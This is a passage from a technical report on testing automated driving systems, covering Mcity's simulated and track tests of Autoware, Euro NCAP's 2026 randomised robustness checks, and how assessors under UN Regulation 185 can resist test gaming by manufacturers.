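The best evidence for the method comes from the 400-metre drives, because Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million of them with randomly drawn traffic. The car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic, but the two crash rates agreed after reweighting. The track tests have no such check, because nobody could run 21 million of them, so the larger speed-ups depend on a calculated comparison.

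Both sides of every comparison used the same model of human driving, so the results show that the method quickly reproduces that model's crash rate, but not that the rate is right for real roads. The model also covered only road layout and moving vehicles, not weather or roadworks. Within those limits, the method is fast enough for a tester to repeat a 117-run test for each new version of a vehicle. The trained traffic also worked for a second simulated vehicle without retraining.

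### The two Mcity tests

Henry Liu's team at Michigan combined fixed scenarios and reweighted traffic in one programme. The Driver Licensing Test checks how a vehicle reacts in known situations, and the Driving Intelligence Test estimates how often it crashes in continuous traffic. The team tried both tests on Autoware.Universe, a newer version of Autoware, in a simulation of the Mcity track with good weather, daylight and a 30 mph speed limit.

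#### The Driver Licensing Test

The team chose the cases in this test systematically. For cut-ins, it took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and described each by the gap and the difference in speed. It then calculated how hard a vehicle would have to brake to avoid a crash, and sorted the possible cases by how rarely human drivers braked that hard. It left out trivial and impossible cases and picked the rest from a grid, with more points where the risk was high. This covers difficult cases better than a random draw would, but it means the share of failed cases is not a crash rate.

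The vehicle drives each case three times. One collision fails the case, one failed case fails the scenario, and one failed scenario fails the whole test. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. (The paper's introduction gives eight, but its results table shows six.) It failed 224 of the 723 cases:

| Failed scenario | Cases | Failed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the lane | 51 | 51 |
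| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 26 |
| Vehicle merges into the roundabout | 74 | 55 |
| Vehicle turns right as Autoware goes straight | 72 | 39 |
| Vehicle turns left as Autoware goes straight | 57 | 21 |
| Vehicle cuts in | 46 | 14 |
| Autoware turns right as another vehicle goes straight | 37 | 11 |
| Vehicle in the next lane drifts over | 46 | 7 |

Autoware passed all 50 cases with a pedestrian on a crosswalk and failed most of the cases with a pedestrian but no crosswalk. In one low-risk case, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start, and Autoware hit them after braking very late and at no more than 2.5 m/s². The simulator had given Autoware the exact positions of everyone on the road, so perception errors did not cause the collision. A test with only the crosswalk cases would have missed these failures.

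The number of runs limits what a pass can show. The 50 crosswalk cases make 150 runs, so by the 3/n rule, passing them all shows, at best, that the failure rate in such cases is below 2%. So few runs can reveal basic incompetence but not establish safety. By contrast, a vehicle that crashed in only 1 of every 1,000 runs would have an 89% chance of failing at least one of the full 2,169 runs.

The team also tried two of the scenarios on a real Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5, using a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms. They added only a precise GPS receiver to the Tesla, and the test system sent the car no information. This shows that an outside body can run the test without the manufacturer's data. The Tesla passed all ten cases, but a system that failed a quarter of such cases would still have a 6% chance of passing ten in a row.

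#### The Driving Intelligence Test

In the second test, Autoware drove laps of a route with junctions and roundabouts, among simulated drivers who behaved differently on each lap. These drivers sometimes failed to notice a vehicle, a light or a sign for a while, and these lapses started the crashes. The team increased the rate of dangerous errors by up to 3,000 times, then reweighted the results to correct for this.

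After about 3,500 laps, Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, or one crash in about 330 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash about once in 333,000 miles, so Autoware's estimated rate was around 1,000 times higher.

The laps also revealed faults that the fixed scenarios had not:

- Autoware got stuck in a small roundabout when another vehicle edged in at one particular position. The developers fixed this after the team reported it.
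- When it had right of way, it did not slow for aggressive drivers until they were already in its path.
- It stopped in the middle of a junction for a car that was facing a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic lights.

Modest inaccuracies in the traffic model could not account for a factor of 1,000, so the conclusion that Autoware drove far worse than people holds. The exact figure is less reliable. The simulated drivers crashed among themselves 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00, but the team had tuned the drivers' mistakes to the same crash data, so the match is not independent evidence. The drivers also kept their distance using a standard formula, and in 2021 members of the same group had found that such formulas produced unnatural traffic and could not be used directly for this purpose. The added mistakes address part of that problem.

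A comparison with the 2023 track test suggests how much the set-up matters. If the 21 million random tests figure comes from the 30-crash rule, the earlier version of Autoware crashed about 1.4 times per million tests on the same track. Differences in test length cannot explain the gap between that rate and 3 crashes per 1,000 miles. Both the software and the simulated traffic had changed, and it is unclear from the two results which change was responsible.

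The scoring also has a weakness, because the team excluded laps in which the vehicle behaved abnormally, for example by getting stuck. That is reasonable when the simulator is at fault, but a developer could exploit it by making the vehicle freeze, much as CARLA entrants gained by stopping early. An approval body using this test should count such laps and report them next to the crash rate.

### When to believe a simulator

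Apart from the track runs, all of these results come from simulation. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) explains that a simulator that is easier than real driving hides failures and creates false confidence, while one that is harder makes developers waste time on failures that would never happen on the road. Different simulators can also give different results for the same system.

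Whether a simulator is good enough depends on its use. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that a simulator adequate for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. The Mcity simulation, for example, bypassed Autoware's perception altogether. The study also reports that the system on the road may differ slightly from the one developers first tested, because they often compress a neural network to fit the car's computer.

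New UN rules require manufacturers to ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). ISO/PAS 34506, published on 7 October 2026 (ISO, 2026), offers a common way to check these tools. The University of Warwick and Transport Canada led the work on it. The check covers three levels: how well a simulation environment performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it (Highways News, *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*).

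Looking at how a simulator will be used is valuable because even a good simulator can give unreliable results when used for a purpose it was not built for. But the ISO document does not cover the validation of individual models, such as those of a camera or of the car's handling. A qualified simulator could therefore still contain a camera model that makes pedestrians too easy to see in the rain, so the assessor has to ask for separate evidence that such models are valid. The document also does not assess the ADS itself. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard needs.

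Testers can check a simulator's results by repeating its tests with other methods. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared pure simulation, a set-up with a real vehicle in the loop, mixed reality and fully real driving. Mixed reality, which combines real and virtual elements as the Michigan track tests do, best reproduced the failures seen in real driving.

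*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes a cheaper check: rerun each failed scenario in three simulators and treat the failure as a real fault only if it occurs in all three. This is a good way to decide what to fix first but a risky rule for licensing, because the one simulator that shows a failure may be the only one that models the cause, such as glare from a low sun. Agreement isn't proof of a real fault either, since all three simulators may share a mistake.

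#### Learning the simulator instead of the road

The gap is likely to grow when developers train in the tester's simulator. In Mcity's fixed scenarios, the other road users keep a constant speed and never react. A system trained on these scenarios could learn to pass just behind a crossing pedestrian, because the pedestrians never hesitate or turn back. In simulated traffic, it could learn to force its way into small gaps, because the formula that controls the other drivers always makes them brake. In both cases, its score would rise while it became more dangerous on the road. New scenarios in the same simulator would not reveal the danger, because their pedestrians and drivers would behave the same way.

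A tester can check for overfitting to the developers' simulator by running matched scenarios in that simulator and in a second one kept from the developers, with different graphics and a different model of human behaviour. If the system does much worse in the second simulator, it may have overfitted to the first, but the second may also be harder or less realistic. Running other systems in both would help to separate these explanations, since a harder simulator should lower every system's scores.

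Testers can then estimate how many of the simulated passes are false by repeating some of them on a track. Repeating only the simulated failures would not reveal the false passes, which are the source of false confidence. If a tester repeats 60 randomly chosen passes and sees no failures, the tester can be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that fewer than 5% of the simulated passes are false. Most of those 60 will probably be easy cases, so the tester can learn more from the same number of runs by choosing more of the scenarios that the vehicle passed narrowly, as long as the results are reweighted.

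## Varying and withholding test conditions so that they cannot be rehearsed

Even well-chosen scenarios become less informative once developers can practise them. A tester can make rehearsal harder by keeping scenarios secret, drawing them at random from a published range, or writing new ones for each round of testing. A tester can also ask developers to state what their system can do, then check a random sample of those claims. All four methods have drawbacks, mostly in fairness or in how well results can be compared.

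### What each method costs

| Method | What developers don't know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secret scenarios | What the test contains | Scenarios leak, and a failed applicant can't check that the test was fair |
| Random draws from a published range | Which cases will come up | Luck affects the score |
| New scenarios each cycle | What the next cycle contains | Scores from different cycles are hard to compare |
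| Claims checked at random | Which claims the tester will check | Some false claims get through |

Test conditions are hard to keep secret, as Britain's driving-test routes showed, and even harder to keep secret from the developer of an ADS, because the vehicle's sensors record the test. After a single run, the developer has a detailed recording and can rebuild the scenario in simulation. The tester could require the developer to delete the recording, but a developer whose system failed needs it to find the fault.

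The developer may also need the recording for an appeal. A failed applicant can reasonably ask whether the scenario was inside the system's ODD and whether a careful driver could have avoided the crash. The tester can't answer properly without revealing the scenario. One compromise is for the tester to use each secret scenario for one round of tests, then publish and retire it. The tester can also lodge the scenarios and pass criteria with an independent body before testing, so that applicants can later confirm that nobody changed them. These steps make appeals possible, but the tester needs a steady supply of new scenarios to replace the retired ones.

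Random draws are easier to defend, because applicants know the range in advance. They have to prepare for all of it, which is what the tester wants if the range represents real driving. The drawback is that scores depend partly on luck. Suppose two vehicles each avoid a crash in 80% of the cases in the range, and each faces ten cases drawn at random. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 13 percentage points, so one vehicle could easily score 70% and the other 90%. Giving both the same ten cases would make the comparison fairer, but only if the second developer doesn't find out what the first one faced.

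If scores fall when the scenarios change each cycle, the tester can't easily tell whether the new set is harder or developers had tuned their systems to the old one. The same doubt arose when new questions entered the British theory test. Rerunning last cycle's vehicles doesn't resolve this doubt, because they may have been tuned to the old set. The tester can better compare the difficulty of the two sets by using a reference driver model that nobody has tuned to either.

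### Why Euro NCAP changed its test

Euro NCAP's 2026 rating combines random draws, regular renewal and checked claims. Its crash-avoidance part covers driver assistance, mainly automatic emergency braking, rather than ADSs, but it is a large attempt to solve the same problem, and its rules are public.

Two Euro NCAP officials have said that carmakers tuned their systems to the old tests. Adriano Palao, Euro NCAP's technical manager for driver assistance, said in Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up* that small changes, such as shifting the car slightly to one side or adding another car next to the target, had a "tremendous effect" on how well systems performed. He concluded that some makers were "sub-optimising their systems to perform well in our tests", while others took a thorough approach aimed at real driving.

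Smy reports in *Euro NCAP to stop automakers 'gaming' crash tests with real-world testing* that Secretary General Michiel van Ratingen attributed this to the rating's incentives. He said a company that pays its engineers to deliver five stars will get a car optimised for five stars. He called this the downside of Euro NCAP and said the organisation had to move away from "single point" tests, which use one speed and one configuration. Neither official named a carmaker.

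#### The pilot research

Palao, Schram and colleagues, in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, describe tests on four unnamed vehicles. In one basic scenario, an adult runs across the road from the far side. In another, the car approaches a stationary car from behind. The researchers then introduced variations such as these:

- They parked a car at the roadside, or put cones there.
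- They added a speed bump.
- They dressed the pedestrian in a dark dress or a high-visibility jacket.
- They hid part of the pedestrian behind a cyclist.
- They turned the stationary car to a different angle.
- They made the test car weave by about 0.2 or 0.4 metres.

Some systems scored highly in the basic scenario but responded much less effectively when a parked car or a few traffic cones were nearby. Across the research, changes to the target's speed, direction or starting position caused problems more often than changes to its appearance or surroundings. Most systems coped with a wider range of vehicle speeds and impact positions until they had very little time to react.

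These results fit the officials' account but don't prove it. A parked car makes the scene harder for the sensors to interpret, so a system that nobody had tuned to the test might also do worse. The results with cones are stronger evidence, because cones that hide nobody should make the task only slightly harder. But the cause could still be a general weakness, since the learned drivers in Fail2Drive also did worse when cones were changed, and nobody had tuned them to Euro NCAP. Palao and colleagues call the research exploratory and qualitative, and four vehicles are too few to show how common the problem is. The research does show that, whatever the reason, a good result in the basic scenario was poor evidence of how some cars would brake on a cluttered street.

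### How the 2026 rating works

Each car gets a crash-avoidance score out of 100, and 60 of those points are for frontal collisions. About 80% of the frontal points (48) are for a "standard range" of conditions. Another 10% (6) are for an "extended range", with higher speeds or smaller overlaps between the vehicles. The last 10% (6) are for "robustness layers", which are small changes to conditions such as the target's speed, position or heading, the lighting, or roadside clutter.

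The procedure in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) works like this:

1. Euro NCAP publishes a grid of test cases for each scenario.
2. Before testing starts, the carmaker predicts the result in every cell of the grid. In most scenarios, green means no crash, while yellow, orange, brown and red stand for increasingly fast impacts. The maker can base its predictions on simulation or simply claim them without evidence.
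3. Euro NCAP picks three to five standard cells and two extended cells at random in each scenario, leaving out any that the maker predicted would be red. A laboratory tests them.
4. Euro NCAP also picks one robustness layer at random for each scenario, and the laboratory adds it to the standard-range tests. If the car does worse than the rules for that layer allow, the layer fails, and the laboratory repeats the test without it.
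5. If the car falls short of the prediction without a layer, the maker can pay for two more runs. The car has to match the prediction in both.
6. Failed checks reduce the score for the whole scenario.

The laboratory allows a difference of 2 km/h between the measured and predicted impact speeds, since results vary slightly between test sites. A car earns robustness points in a scenario only if it gets at least half of the standard-range points, so a carmaker can't use them to make up for a poor basic system.

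#### From four cases to 77

One scenario tests whether the car brakes in time when the car ahead brakes. It used to have four cases, which combined two following distances with two levels of braking by the car ahead, all at the same speed and impact position. A developer could prepare for each of those cases individually.

The new grid has 11 speeds, from 30 to 130 km/h, and seven impact positions, which makes 77 cells. The impact position is where the centre of the target would meet the front of the car if the car didn't brake. At 50% the target is straight ahead, while at −25% or 125% its centre is outside the edge of the car, so two vehicles of equal width overlap by only a quarter of their width.

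Within the grid, the following distance is always one second and the car ahead always slows at 4 m/s². These two factors vary only in the robustness layers, by up to 0.5 seconds and 2 m/s².

A calculation shows why such a layer matters. Suppose both cars are travelling at 60 km/h, and the test car starts braking at 8 m/s² 1.5 seconds after the car ahead begins to slow. The gap shrinks by 9 metres before the speeds match. A one-second gap is 16.7 metres, so the test car easily avoids a collision. A half-second gap is only 8.3 metres, so it hits the car ahead at about 8 km/h. The test car would still pass this layer, because a shorter following distance counts as a harder variation, and most harder variations only require a result better than red, which at 60 km/h begins at an impact speed of 30 km/h.

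In one layer, a pedestrian walking out from the near side starts 3 metres from the middle of the car's path instead of 4. At a walking speed of 5 km/h, this gives the car 0.7 seconds less to react, which is the time it takes to travel 10 metres at 50 km/h. In another layer, a human takes over the steering and accelerator from the robots a few seconds before the crash, because real drivers don't hold a perfectly steady course. The protocol suggests that this driver look at a phone or the car's screen so that they don't react to the target.

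### What spot checks can catch

If a share p of a maker's claims is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% of the claims are false, 10 spot checks have a 65% chance of finding at least one false claim, and 29 checks have a 95% chance. If only 1% are false, it takes 299 checks to reach 95%. Spot checks are therefore good at exposing widespread exaggeration but bad at finding a rare, dangerous failure.

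If a maker claims some performance everywhere, Euro NCAP's frontal tests include 79 track checks in the standard range and 50 in the extended range. If 10% of the claims in every scenario were false, these checks would almost certainly find at least one false claim. But if 10% of the claims were false in just one scenario, and that scenario got three standard-range checks, those three checks would have a 27% chance of finding one.

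Deterrence also depends on the penalty. With three checks, a maker that based its predictions on simulation keeps 67% of a scenario's standard-range points after one failure and 33% after two. A maker that gave no evidence for its predictions also keeps 67% after one failure, but loses them all after two.

Suppose a car avoids the crash in 90% of the cells in a scenario, and would be rated red in the others. An honest maker scores 90%. If the maker instead claims that every cell is green, without evidence, its average score is

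0.9³ × 100% + 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² × 67% = 89%

Bluffing therefore lowers the maker's score by about one percentage point on average. With predictions from simulation, the average is exactly 90%, so bluffing doesn't lower it at all. The scoring alone barely discourages this kind of bluff, though simulated predictions must also meet separate acceptance criteria, and public embarrassment may deter makers more than the lost points. The scoring discourages smaller exaggerations much more. If the remaining 10% of cells are really yellow, which earns three-quarters of a point per cell, an honest maker scores 97.5%, while one that claims green everywhere without evidence still averages 89%.

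An approval body could make the penalty heavier. If a single failed check removed all the points for the scenario, the bluff in the first example would score 73% on average. The tester would then need to allow retests, so that an honest developer didn't lose all those points because of one badly run test. But Euro NCAP's retest rule also helps unreliable systems. A car that avoids the crash in half of its runs in a given cell has a 62.5% chance of passing, because it can pass on the first run or on both retests. A tester interested in reliability should also record the first result.

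Checking a maker's claims makes the score depend much less on luck than an ordinary random draw does. If a maker claims only what its car can do consistently, it should get the same score whichever cells Euro NCAP checks. Two equally good cars with honest makers should therefore score the same, even though they face different tests.

### What makers can still rehearse

Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) is public and sets out 18 arrangements of roadside clutter, with distances, for pedestrian and cyclist tests. In one, a street-light pole 23 cm thick stands 1 to 1.5 metres from the pedestrian's path. Others use four bollards, two parked bicycles or a dark SUV. A carmaker can build the same layouts on its own track and practise them.

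Practising 18 layouts takes more work than practising one and may lead developers towards a general solution, but nobody can tell from the official score whether it has. The traffic cones and speed bumps from the pilot research aren't among the published clutter layouts, so a tester could use them as a held-out test. If new cars handled the published layouts well but still braked late near cones, that would suggest that their makers had prepared for the published list, much as some carmakers had strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS tested.

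The grids are fixed too. Van Ratingen said the aim was to choose a range of speeds and configurations in which Euro NCAP can "test whatever we think is interesting to test". In 2026, however, the checks come from grid cells spaced 10 km/h apart in the car's speed, so they can miss faults at speeds in between. The layer with a human driver adds a little variation.

Some cells are exempt from routine track checks because the test would be too dangerous or the platforms that carry the targets can't move fast enough. The exemption covers the three highest speeds in the braking scenario, which make up 21 of its 77 cells, and every head-on test. The maker has to provide simulations or its own track data for cases that Euro NCAP picks at random, and Euro NCAP can still order a physical test. This is better than accepting the maker's claim without evidence, but the maker still produces the evidence.

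The same is true of most perception layers, such as rain, fog, low sun or a target of an unusual colour. Makers support their claims with data from real driving, and Euro NCAP can ask for track tests of only a few of these layers, including darkness and clutter. Under the published weights, about 4.3 of the 6 robustness points for frontal collisions depend on makers' field data. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that the programme is "not fully independent" in this area and call the arrangement transitional.

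The low weight of robustness is probably a bigger weakness. A car could fail every robustness layer and still earn up to 54 of the 60 frontal points, because the laboratory repeats a failed check without the layer. In the braking scenario, one layer is worth 0.2 / 9, or about 0.02 points. The car loses more points if it fails the same layer in two scenarios with the same kind of road user, because the layer then counts as failed in every scenario with that kind of road user. Even so, a maker with a limited budget would usually gain more by improving standard-range results. Palao and colleagues accept that a car with limited robustness can still get a moderate to good rating.

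#### Euro NCAP's reasons

Palao and colleagues attribute these compromises to the need for repeatable tests and a manageable workload. Euro NCAP assessed more than 120 vehicles in 2025, and several laboratories have to get the same result from the same car. Robots therefore steer the vehicles, and the test car has to stay within 5 cm of its intended path in most scenarios. Rain and low sun are hard to reproduce that precisely.

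Publishing the layers helps laboratories set up the same test and shows makers what to improve. Carmakers also sat on the working group that developed the scheme over three years. Their knowledge probably made it more practical, but they also learned early what the test would contain. Euro NCAP wanted a gradual change that the industry could plan for. That makes sense for a consumer rating, which works by getting makers to improve their cars. An approval body has less reason to accept such predictability, since its main job is to find out whether a system is safe enough.

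### The first results

Euro NCAP had published three rounds of results under the new rules by late November 2026. Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026) announced results for the first two cars in July. Euro NCAP (2026) added four cars in September, and Hesse (2026), in *Euro NCAP 2026*, lists ten more from November. The table gives results with standard equipment.

| Round | Cars | Crash-avoidance scores | Five-star cars |
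|---|---|---|---|
| July | 2 | 83–89% | 2 |
| September | 4 | 66–77% | 3 |
| November | 10 | 58–87% | 9 |

Of the 16 cars, 14 got five stars. Euro NCAP (2025) gave five stars to 18 of 23 cars in the last big round before the change, so the tougher rules have not made the top rating rarer so far. This is weak evidence about tuning, because the cars differ and the whole rating system changed. Makers may have improved their cars, or those with good cars may have come forward first. The thresholds will also rise. According to Hesse, Euro NCAP singled out the Mercedes-Benz GLE as already meeting the 2027 five-star standard.

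The crash-avoidance scores vary more than the stars do. Euro NCAP found that the Geely E2's emergency braking did well in some scenarios and lost heavily in others, yet the car scored 72% for crash avoidance and got five stars. This variation between scenarios doesn't show how the car responded to small changes within one. The public summary in Euro NCAP's *BMW iX3* (2026) gives no separate robustness score for crash avoidance either. To find out whether the new rules have reduced tuning, researchers would need each car's results with and without the layers, and preferably some unpublished variations.

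#### Testing on ordinary roads

The 2026 rating also includes a test that is harder to rehearse. Testers drive each car about 2,000 km on public roads and record how often it identifies the speed limit correctly. The BMW iX3 was correct in 86% of cases, the Zeekr 7GT in 79% and the Aion UT in 68%.

Varying the route also makes these results harder to compare. The BMW's route went through Italy, France, Germany and Austria, while the Zeekr's went through Spain and France. Some of the seven-point difference between the cars may come from differences in the roads and signs. Testers could reduce this problem by driving two cars in convoy, or by comparing them only on roads that both had covered.

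### Plans for 2029

Euro NCAP renews its test protocols every three years (Euro NCAP, 2025). Palao and colleagues describe a move from fixed test points to ranges for 2029. A manufacturer would declare the speeds, impact positions and angles that its system can handle, and Euro NCAP would test the system across many combinations of these, with added changes in light or weather. Robustness should also count for more in future cycles, and Euro NCAP is looking for ways to rely less on manufacturers' data. The low-speed collision tests, which so far have only wider ranges, are due to get robustness layers.

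Smy reports that road testing will expand in 2029 from speed-limit recognition to other driver assistance systems, with test drivers covering long distances in varied conditions. Developers would find these drives harder to rehearse for, and test drivers can notice when a system brakes for no reason or steers badly. But emergencies are too rare on ordinary roads for the drives to replace track tests and simulation.

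### Adapting the method to an ADS

An approval body could ask an ADS developer for the same kind of declaration. For example, a developer might claim that its system avoids every pedestrian who steps out at least 1.5 seconds before impact, at speeds up to 50 km/h, by day or night. After the developer freezes the software, the body would draw exact test values at random from those ranges, so that 43.7 km/h is as likely as 40. The body should set the minimum range, because otherwise a developer could pass by claiming very little.

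Euro NCAP's robots hold the car at a set speed until emergency braking starts, but an automated driving system may slow down early, as Waymo's did in track tests. The tester would therefore have to score anticipation and emergency braking separately.

The tester should also decide how to divide the available runs. It might use 30 of 100 runs for a fixed set of public cases, so that vehicles can be compared easily. Another 50 could check randomly chosen claims by the developer, which would give a 92% chance of finding at least one false claim if 5% are false. The last 20 could use unpublished kinds of variation, with the tester disclosing each kind after the result and replacing it before testing the next applicant. Twenty runs would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, but if the vehicle did much worse than on the public cases, the tester would still have reason to investigate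 before approving it.

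## Using test results in an approval decision

An approval body uses test results to decide whether to grant approval, refuse it or grant it with conditions. The newest international rules give test scores a fairly small part in that decision. In June 2026 the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's (UNECE) World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two matching texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). They require an ADS to drive at least as well as a competent human driver and to record safety-relevant data for later oversight, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

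The texts rely more on audited safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass-or-fail criteria. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained this in a session report published with UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The advantage is that developers have no fixed test to rehearse, but the approach also gives more weight to documents that the manufacturer writes and to the assessor's judgement of them.

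### Legal status

Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The formal notice to them, United Nations (2026), is dated 30 July 2026. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the members object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. It won't bind a country that objects.

GTR 26 has largely the same content but falls under a 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs. Each member is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. European authorities test and approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA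 is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It is taking comments until July 2027, according to documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

A separate guidance document will explain how to interpret both texts. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption, so the first assessors may have to work from a draft.

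### From a test score to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) describes it as having to show that the system can safely perform the whole driving task. For pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans, part of the argument might consist of five claims:

1. The developer knows the ways in which this happens within the ODD.
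2. The test cases represent them.
3. The simulator and the track reproduce what matters about them.
4. The system meets the pass criterion in the test cases.
5. The cars will run the software that was tested, and the developer will notice and correct any failures.

A test score is direct evidence only for claim 4. If an assessor is 95% sure of each claim, and the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or 77%. A perfect score that made claim 4 certain would raise that chance only to 81%. Training for the test can weaken the argument if it makes claim 2 false in the course of making claim 4 true.

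Setting out the claims like this lets the assessor see which ones have little evidence. The audit of the manufacturer's safety management system (how the company organises its safety work) mainly supports claim 5. The drawback is that the manufacturer selects the evidence and writes the argument, so the assessor has to look for missing claims as well as weak ones.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most American carmakers, supported GTR 26 but objected that it sets no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so the duty to test could be open-ended. The Alliance also argued that the standard of a competent and careful human driver has no measurable baseline, and that the outcome of a review of a company's processes depends on who carries it out.

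These criticisms are fair, but precise numbers would not settle every case. The two driver models in Regulation 157 are precise, yet they can give opposite results for the same cut-in. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a July 2026 proposal for the guidance document treats the human driver as a general concept and calls for manufacturers to explain how they apply it. This would let each manufacturer choose its own reference driver, so the assessor should check that choice against real near-crashes.

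### What the assessor checks

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the parts of Regulation 185 that deal with coverage. In those passages, the assessor has to check four things:

- **Scenario selection.** The manufacturer must describe how it identified, generated and selected scenarios. They have to include ordinary driving, critical situations that need prompt action, and failures such as a broken sensor. Some must require the ADS to start a fallback manoeuvre.
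- **Coverage metrics and targets.** The manufacturer must state how it measured coverage of the ODD and its boundaries, and what level it was aiming for.
- **Combined coverage.** Simulation, track tests and road tests must together cover enough to support the safety case.
- **Suitability of the tests.** The assessor judges the whole set for coverage, consistency and relevance.

Miles driven can count as evidence under the regulation, because road testing is one of the three required kinds of test, but a large mileage with no account of what happened during it would not be enough. Foretellix therefore goes too far in concluding that miles driven are not evidence. It also has a commercial interest in how strictly people read the regulation.

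The quoted passages call for "reasonable" coverage but give no percentage or number of tests. A proposal in the European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) encourages manufacturers to justify how many scenarios they chose, but removes an earlier reference to statistical methods for setting sample sizes. Assessors can still do the statistics themselves. By the 3/n rule, 60 fallback tests without a failure show, at best, that the manoeuvre fails less than 5% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on how often the cars will need the manoeuvre.

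The British government has pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa (GlobalAutoRegs). These mismatches matter because a developer short of time will work on what the assessor checks, much as carmakers improved front seats and neglected rear ones while crash tests had no dummy in the back.

### How developers could game a coverage target

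The European Commission's separate proposal, *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), lists four items for judging coverage: the operational environment, the behavioural competencies, the types of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road. According to a footnote, no single item can robustly document coverage. Using all four makes it harder to reach a coverage target by simplifying one list. The Commission also wants assessors to consider how the items depend on each other, because a system may have given way correctly many times and driven in heavy rain many times without ever having given way correctly in heavy rain.

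Even so, a developer could reach such a target without learning much about its system, for example by testing only the easiest case in each category. A category such as "pedestrian at night, 40 to 50 km/h" might be marked as covered after one run at 40 km/h with the pedestrian 40 metres away. Regulation 185 partly guards against this, because coverage can also count the skills the system demonstrated, but one easy run can demonstrate a skill too.

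Combining the three kinds of test can also hide gaps. Suppose the ODD has 1,000 categories, and the developer has simulated 900 of them, encountered 300 on the road and tested 50 on a track. Combined coverage is at least 90%, but at most 350 categories were covered on a road or track. The others may well include those simulators reproduce worst, such as low sun on a wet road. Amendments in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. An assessor can compare those limitations with a list of the categories tested only in simulation.

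A more general check is to measure coverage on traffic the developer has not seen. The assessor could take 300 random situations from recordings made within the ODD and look for a matching category for each in the developer's list, using rules fixed beforehand. If every situation has a match, the assessor can be 95% confident that the list leaves out less than 1% of situations like those in the recordings. The assessor could then run some of the 300 in a simulator to see whether the system can handle them.

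### Confirmatory tests

After reviewing the manufacturer's evidence, the assessor runs confirmatory tests. Under a proposal in the European Commission's *ADS* (2026), the choice of scenarios depends on the system, its operational design domain (ODD) and the claims in the safety case. The tests may be virtual if the simulator is suitable.

Under a proposal in SAE's *ADS* (2026), these tests would verify that the manufacturer's results are accurate, except for road tests that nobody can repeat exactly. Repeating the manufacturer's own cases would expose false or careless reporting but not narrow tuning, because a system tuned to those cases will pass them again.

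A second SAE proposal, also called *ADS* (2026), is more useful against tuning. It would let the assessor identify missing situations and ask for evidence about them. The assessor could also vary the starting conditions, parameter ranges or assumptions about the environment, and examine what happens when the system leaves its ODD. But the manufacturer would supply the extra evidence under agreed protocols, so it would know the new cases before running them. The assessor should therefore withhold some cases and run them independently, as Euro NCAP does with its random checks.

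Another question is what happens after a failure. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) sets out a proposed procedure:

1. The assessor gives the results to the manufacturer.
2. The manufacturer runs the same tests.
3. If it gets consistent results, it develops a remedy and gives the assessor evidence for it.
4. If it gets different results, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree what to do next.

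The manufacturer should have this chance, because the assessor may have set up a test badly. But the procedure works poorly for intermittent faults. If a system fails a case in 20% of runs, a single rerun by the manufacturer will pass 80% of the time, which leaves a real fault open to dispute. The two sides should instead agree in advance on a number of runs and count every failure, including the original.

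Once the assessor has revealed the failed case, the developer can fix that case alone, so the assessor should test the new version on variations the developer has not seen. If the system was driving at 45 km/h when it hit a pedestrian who came from behind a white van, the new tests should use other vehicles, speeds and pedestrians. This uses up scenarios quickly. UNECE's working party on automated vehicles has set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios (GlobalAutoRegs), which could help authorities build a larger supply. But if manufacturers can read the shared scenarios too, they can train for them as they can for any published test.

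### How far the EU and China fix their scenarios

The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, in place since 2022, fix more in advance. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets parameters for relevant traffic scenarios and criteria for assessing the manufacturer's safety concept. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has published guidance on the regulation's scenario-based approach, safety targets and acceptance criteria. An addendum, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), explains testing and the ODD further.

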